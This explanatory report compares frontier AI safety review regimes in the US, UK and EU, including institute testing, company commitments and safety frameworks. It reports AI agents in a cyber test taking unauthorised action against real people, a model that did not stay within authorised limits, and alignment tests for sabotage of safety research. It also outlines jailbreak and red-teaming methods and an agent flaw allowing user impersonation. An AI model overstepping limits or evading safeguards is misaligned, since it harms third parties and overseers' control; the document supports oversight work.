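# Frontier AI Safety Review: Voluntary Testing, Mandatory Reporting and the EU AI Act Compared

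## What is a safety review of a frontier AI model, and how did today's regimes arise?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A safety review examines the serious harm such a model could cause or help people cause, and the measures its developer has taken against that harm. Reviewers concentrate on large-scale harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human guidance) that escape their operators' control.

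Governments learn about these risks in three ways. In the UK, and at the federal level in the US, developers volunteer their models for testing, mainly to two public bodies. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety documents and report incidents. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers, which it calls "providers", to notify the European Commission of their most capable models, evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The oldest of these arrangements dates from November 2023.

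### Capabilities, safeguards and procedures

A review can have three different objects: what the model can do, how well its protections hold, and how the company behaves.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not the public version would do it for a customer. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the "capture the flag" challenge, which the institute uses extensively. Testers hide a "flag", usually a short string of text, in a computer system for the model to find. They connect the model to software tools and a prompting procedure, together called scaffolding, which let it work through many steps and recover from errors. A model that returns the right string has shown the skill the task was designed to test, and a program can score the result without a human judge. Testers can make the tasks harder by requiring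 more steps.

A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections withstand misuse, not how much the model knows. A tester might take a request that the model refuses, such as one for help making a chemical weapon, and try to get an answer by rewording the request or splitting it into pieces that look harmless. AISI has specialists attack models in this way, a practice known as red-teaming. Developers who learn which attacks worked can then fix the weaknesses.

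Mixing up the two kinds of test can spoil the results of both. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score badly on a test of biological knowledge, even if it knows the answers. AI Security Institute staff therefore include breaking safeguards among their methods for finding out what a model can do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also distinguished capabilities from safeguards, counting a model with dangerous capabilities as dangerous even if its developer supplied it to users with safeguards.

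Finally, a review can examine the developer's procedures: its safety framework (its written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold), its protection of the model against theft, and its handling of incidents. Such a review need not involve the model at all. Illinois has gone furthest among the states. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) describes annual independent compliance audits there from 2028. Such an audit could find that a company fully followed its framework without establishing whether the framework was any good.

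None of these reviews certifies that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute, looking back on its first year, judged the science too immature for outside evaluations to show with confidence that a particular system is safe.

### Five degrees of force

Regimes differ in how much they demand of a developer. The weakest demand is a published promise stating what the company will test for and what it will do about the results. Companies have made such promises voluntarily, but a law can also require them. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to maintain and publish safety frameworks since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news report on the state laws. Each company still writes its own framework.

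A notification goes further, because the company must tell an authority that a model exists or has crossed a threshold. The authority then knows whom to question, but may not yet know anything about how dangerous the model is. In the EU, this duty falls on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the upper tier of the AI Act. In a related duty, companies must report incidents to an authority after something has gone wrong. The Paypers gives the deadlines for these reports as 72 hours in New York, from the start of 2027, and 15 days in California.

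Evaluation by the developer comes next. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment and mitigation among the duties for models with systemic risk, along with notification, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The developer knows the model best and has the easiest access to it, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

Outside evaluation addresses that conflict of interest. AI Security Institute staff argue that independent testers are more credible partly because they choose which risks to examine, and that state testers can also draw on national security expertise. British and American government testers do this work by agreement with the companies.

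The strictest requirement is prior approval, also called licensing or preclearance, which bars a developer from releasing a model until an authority consents. No current regime in the UK, the EU, the US federal government or the three states formally requires it. An EU provider must notify the Commission but need not wait for permission. The US executive order of June 2026 on voluntary review specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

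A bill now before the US Congress shows what prior approval could look like. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so even this bill would not always require explicit approval.

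Governments can stop access to a model without a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the Trump administration required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

How demanding a regime is also doesn't depend on whether developers can refuse to take part. AISI's testers examine a model far more closely than anyone does under California's law, but a company may turn them away, whereas California's lighter requirements are binding. Dividing regimes into "voluntary" and "mandatory" therefore leaves out how much each one involves.

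### Six dimensions for judging a regime

Two regimes with the same requirement can still differ greatly in what their reviews reveal and what action follows. They differ along six dimensions.

- Which models trigger the review? Many rules use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, since a company can work out the figure before anyone has tested anything. AI Security Institute staff have used compute as a guide too, and concede that it could miss other risky systems. A regime can also go by measured capability, as the US order of June 2026 does, or by the size of the company: New York's law applies above 500 million dollars in annual revenue.
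- When does it act? The choices run from training through release to the years of use that follow. A model can become more capable after release, for instance when its developer connects it to web search or when outsiders discover a new way of getting more out of it. A regime that looks only once, before release, will not see this.
- Who tests? It may be the developer, a government institute or a private firm. Gottheimer contends that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that the big developers can limit the access of private evaluators and dispense with their evaluations.
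- How deep does the access go? Some testers get only the product that customers use. Others get a version with reduced safeguards, permission to train the model further, or records of how the company built it. Testers with shallow access are more likely to underestimate a model.
- Who sees the results? Findings may stay with the developer and the authority or reach the public. The early US testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as the Congressional Research Service observes, did not provide for public transparency about the tests.
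- What follows from a bad result? Possible consequences include a private warning, a duty to fix the problem, a fine or a delayed release, and sometimes there are none. AI Security Institute staff have worked towards capability thresholds, which would settle in advance which test results should trigger which actions.

### From the pledges of 2023 to the American turn of 2026

Today's regimes began in 2023, when leading AI companies voluntarily pledged to the Biden White House that they would develop AI safely, securely and transparently. That November, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed to co-operate on safety testing, according to UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute*.

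The summit also produced the first of the two testing institutes. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a British AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to the technology secretary's letter to Parliament, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), and it opened on 2 November. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as the permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to evaluate frontier models. The staff had begun testing models before release by early February 2024, according to a progress report on the AI Security Institute website.

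In the US the first binding duty came from the president. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days before the British institute opened. Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report on:

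- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them;
- how the models had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

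The order also set provisional reporting thresholds. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their existence, location and total computing power. Developers had to include test results in their reports, but Section 4.2 did not require them to run a particular test or wait for an answer before release.

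The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. It lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Several states later wrote the order's 10^26 threshold into their own laws.

The American institute also outlasted the order. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces the US AI Safety Institute to the 2023 order. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute was announced at the Bletchley summit and housed within NIST. Its 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, so they did not depend on the reporting duty.

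Both institutes then dropped "safety" from their names. The British technology secretary announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material. Along with the new name, the UK government announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

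The American change, on 3 June 2025, was more openly political. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, making voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks, so the testing work continued under the new name.

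The EU had meanwhile passed a law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines or other measures until 2 August 2026.

By then the American government had changed course again. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its cyber-attack abilities. In May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Trump then cancelled the signing of an executive order on advanced AI, reportedly after technology executives objected. On 2 June he signed a narrower version,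 according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). That version, Executive Order 14409, set up the voluntary review.

It is harder to establish how far Mythos caused the turn. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a newsletter article (binarybreakaway, 2026), traces the order directly to Anthropic's announcement. The order names no model, but it selects models for review by their cyber capabilities alone, which fits the newsletter's account. Biden's order had also covered biological weapons and loss of human control.

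CAISI has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, however, according to Space.com's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026). By 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still lists assessments under the name CAISI.

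## What have developers promised, and have they kept their promises?

Companies have made three main sets of promises to governments about testing and disclosure: to the White House in 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. None is legally binding. Many developers have also written safety frameworks, which they are free to rewrite. As far as outsiders can tell, the biggest developers have kept more of their promises than the smaller ones, but the promises rarely gave outsiders a way to check.

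### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set of commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), called the commitments an important first step towards meeting the companies' duty to make their products safe before release.

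There were eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders, for risks that included biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. They promised to share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and with each other. They also promised to publish reports on what their models could do, where the models fell short and how they had performed in safety evaluations. The other five commitments covered:

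- the security of unreleased model weights;
- rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
- research on risks to society;
- work on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which included OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that stayed just behind the leaders had no commitments to meet. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best one (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, is the fullest study of whether the signatories did what they said. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025 did not cancel them.

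### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the second AI safety summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The British government later added more names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which it last updated in February 2025.

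The main promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company would state in advance at what point a severe risk became intolerable, how it would keep its models below that point, and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model. The White House commitments had listed tasks such as red-teaming, but not what a company should do about a bad result.

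### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the company signatories: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023 and 2024, did not sign this time.

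The Accord commits each company to four "layers" of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must also keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
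- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says this could cause legal trouble because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged co-ordination to slow AI development.

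The Accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in some ways, covering training as well as release and involving an outside auditor and the board. But none of its four layers requires a company to publish anything or to share results with the government, both of which the companies had promised Biden. An auditor can also confirm that a company's controls are "operating as intended" without assessing whether those controls are adequate.

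Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* finds no penalties in it, no agency to supervise the companies, no detailed standard for the audits and no named auditors. The text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law. Zuckerberg told reporters the agreement was a start, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

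On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by four senior officials including the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the White House's AI task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October.

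On 3 December, task force members met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, gives the resulting deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. A company can therefore meet the December deadline before its auditor has examined anything. Two months after the signing, no audit under the Accord had been published.

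### How a safety framework works

A promise to "manage serious risks" is vague, so a safety framework is meant to specify in advance what the company will do. The company defines a threshold, a level of capability that would make a model seriously dangerous, and tests whether its models have reached it. If one has, the company must put specified safeguards in place. Named people then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue work on the model or release it.

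Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The early versions tied capability thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", each with stricter protections against misuse and theft than the one below. Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company had not shown that the model crossed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Tests of dangerous capabilities often end without a clear answer, so how a framework treats such doubt matters a great deal.

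OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, since it could do damage inside the company or if stolen. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

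GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of 2026, was the first to go through the top level of this procedure. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities.

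The framework led OpenAI to tighten internal controls before anyone outside the company could use Astra, and to withhold the most dangerous abilities from most customers. Reaching the "Critical" threshold raised the standard of protection that the model needed, but did not prohibit its release. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, chose the tests and decided that Astra's safeguards met the standard.

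### What outsiders found when they checked

Wang and colleagues checked the public record for evidence that the 16 signatories had kept their White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and applied each indicator to every company. A company scored a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases independently and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

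The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The later group had more than 15 months to act before being scored, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the first signatories' high scores may partly reflect what they would have done anyway.

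The results on testing and disclosure were uneven. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the risks on the list. They were also the only two to get the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The study gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only five companies scored anything and none met all three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 21%, and the lower figure must be the right one.

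A zero in this study does not prove that a company broke its promise. Except under the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence of what they did, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scoring could also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study is best read as a measure of what the public could verify at the end of 2024, before any of the models now on the market existed.

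The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or it has not. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Twenty companies had signed by then, so eight had apparently still not published one some months after the deadline. The count does not measure quality, so a framework with vague thresholds counts as much as one that sets out exact tests.

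Developers have also released models without the expected safety documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. Google said the March release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a model card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on their own classification of the model to justify their decisions.

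At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Promises that companies changed

A company can also comply with its framework by changing the requirements. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company also added regular risk reports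 and a published "roadmap" of safety work.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the dangerous models arrive anyway, and the company that stopped has less influence over how people build and use them. A pause makes more sense for a company that is well ahead, because it can give up some of its lead to work on safety without falling behind.

A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. AI companies normally compete closely, so a pledge that lapses under close competition will seldom apply. It also weakens other companies' pledges, since each can point to the others as its reason to continue. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic may well be right about what a single company can achieve, but if so, that is also a reason not to rely on individual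 companies' promises to stop.

Later in the year, both leading developers promised more outside scrutiny. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. It also called for the industry to co-ordinate its pace and for governments to co-operate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

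Outsiders mostly see what a company decides to publish, which is a weakness of all the earlier promises. Embedded evaluators could fix this, but how much they fix depends on who picks them, what they may look at, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The Accord leaves all three questions unsettled for its external auditors.

Companies sometimes hold a model back without outside pressure. At the end of September, Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in the company's own tests. No law or pledge to government required this costly decision, and OpenAI remains free to decide differently about its next model.

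## How do the US and UK institutes test a model before release?

AISI and CAISI can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. Neither institute has a statutory power to demand a model or to stop a release, whatever its testers find. Testing follows much the same steps in both countries. The institute makes an agreement with the developer, gets access to the model, chooses which risks to examine, runs its tests, and reports privately to the developer. It sometimes also publishes its findings. AISI has described most of these steps in detail, while CAISI has disclosed much less.

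### The agreements

The American institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. The new versions reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan, but the institute did not list the changes.

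On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow evaluations before release, further assessments afterwards, joint research, and testing in classified settings. The announcement does not include the terms, so outsiders cannot tell from it how long CAISI gets with a model, or whether a company must submit every major model or may choose which ones to submit.

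The British agreements vary more. The UK government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include a commitment to work with AISI, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, also reported a new research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications.

Microsoft signed agreements with AISI and CAISI on the same day. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft and NIST staff will develop shared data and procedures for adversarial tests. Microsoft expects both partnerships to include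 tests of its frontier models, but neither announcement commits Microsoft to submitting each new model before release.

Since April 2024, an agreement between the two institutes has also allowed them to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the director's job within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

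AISI has a possible conflict of interest of its own, because it tests models from two companies that have promised to support its research. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended, and Microsoft has also promised support, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money goes to research grants, not to testing the companies' models, which makes the conflict smaller but does not remove it.

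### What the testers receive

An ordinary customer uses a model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer's safeguards are switched on in both cases, so this access is too limited for a capability evaluation. AI Security Institute staff therefore ask developers for:

- a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version it plans to release;
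- the ability to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off;
- permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on particular tasks;
- regular discussions with the company's own evaluators, including their internal test results.

Testers with access to both versions can ask each the same question and see how much the safeguards block. They also want guarantees that the company will not log their tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test useless.

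Outsiders seldom know how much access testers get to a given model. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes do not. The best public record concerns tests in 2025. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law-firm summary by Whittaker, reports that OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only versions of its models and let it read the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for misuse. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied internal tools and details of their safeguards.

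Some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, testers may have to know where most people who try fail and what hostile groups can already do. CAISI's agreements allow for such tests in classified settings, and the public is unlikely to see the results.

AISI also protects the companies' secrets. It gives each main developer and each pre-release test its own code name, and it limits access to staff who need it.

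### Choosing the risks

By October 2024 AISI was testing models in four areas: misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on people and society, such as manipulation; the ability to act autonomously; and the strength of safeguards. It has since added alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. AISI has published alignment tests of several Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and has studied whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

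Within each area, staff start with a way harm could occur and work back to the skills it would require. If they are worried about an attacker with little training, they write questions as a beginner would, or take them from recorded conversations with beginners. They often have to test a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and must then show that performance on the substitute is a good indicator of performance on the real task. They also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between different kinds of cyber work, so a poor score in one does not rule out dangerous ability in the others.

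CAISI draws on government experts for its tests of national security risks through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group it convenes. Members regularly give feedback, and evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests. NIST's May announcement does not name the agencies.

One test CAISI helped develop is public in outline. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered. Scale withholds the test data so that developers cannot train on it.

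### Running the tests

AISI does much of the work before the model arrives. Its staff write down the methods, the scoring and the form of the final report, and have colleagues review them, which scientists call preregistration. The staff do this mainly to save time, because a company may be about to release the model. Preregistration also makes it harder for testers to change their standards after seeing the results. The staff leave the exact prompts and settings open because these must suit the particular model.

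The tests themselves come in three tiers, at least in the pilot scheme that AI Security Institute staff described in 2024:

- *Light* tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. They cover many subjects quickly but may miss the most a model can do.
- *Standard* tests take one to two weeks. Testers use them when the light tests suggest that a model has advanced in a worrying area. They try harder to draw out its abilities, devise new attacks on its safeguards and bring in some outside expertise.
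- *Elevated* tests can take several weeks. They involve full red-teaming by experts and sometimes an "uplift" study, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

Testing a model through all three tiers in turn could take more than a month. To gain time, AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier version that resembles the final one. Staff called the tiers an ideal, and the public cannot check how closely the 2026 tests have followed them.

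In a light test, the model might answer hundreds of open-ended questions. Experts write a marking scheme for each question, a second language model marks the answers, and staff compare a sample of its marks with those of human experts. Staff warn against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. They also refine their prompts on different questions from those used for the final score, because using the same ones can inflate the score.

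Results depend heavily on how long testers let a model work. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* allowed 2.5 million tokens per task in a suite of short cyber exercises. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, but without it the best models succeeded too often for the suite to measure their progress. On longer simulated attacks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

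Testing a dangerous model can cause harm. AISI has run cyber tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, to match the conditions of a real attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in the summer of 2026, agents in one such test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible cause. It announced security changes on 1 October. In December, it reported its hardest cyber test, which it had run without internet access.

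### The report to the developer, and a flaw fixed in a day

AISI aims to report to the developer before release, early enough for the developer to act on the findings. The reports are private. In 2024, staff were still working out how to tell a company about results with implications for national security, and how much of their own methods to reveal. The developer decides what to do next, and CAISI's agreements refer only to "voluntary product improvements".

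The clearest example of such an improvement came in July 2025, when CAISI was examining ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further work they got past those protections in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to Whittaker.

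CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it red-teamed the released product. The case is therefore better evidence for continued government testing after release than for testing before it.

AISI's work with OpenAI that year was on biological misuse. Its testers repeatedly attacked the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its rules, and how it trained its classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Both institutes also tested successive versions of the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes found several ways round these classifiers, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic changed the design of the safeguard system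 as well as individual filters.

These accounts come from the companies and the institutes, which all benefit from showing that voluntary testing works. The accounts are specific about what the testers found and what the developers changed, but they all concern weak safeguards or security flaws. A company can fix these and still sell the product. If testers find that the model itself is dangerously capable, the developer may have to restrict it or hold it back, which would cost much more. None of the changes in Whittaker's summary was a delayed or cancelled release.

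### What AISI publishes

AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 but has published only part of what it learned. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of tests and gave combined results to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Results on named models appear in separate blog posts and technical reports, many of them about cyber attacks.

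The practice of publishing results for named models dates to 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release. They published their findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Developers have long since released more capable models, but the tests remain of interest because two governments worked together and made their findings public.

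The most closely watched results of 2026 come from "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into. A range requires the model to plan and carry out a long attack, unlike a capture-the-flag exercise, which tests one skill at a time. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network and has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

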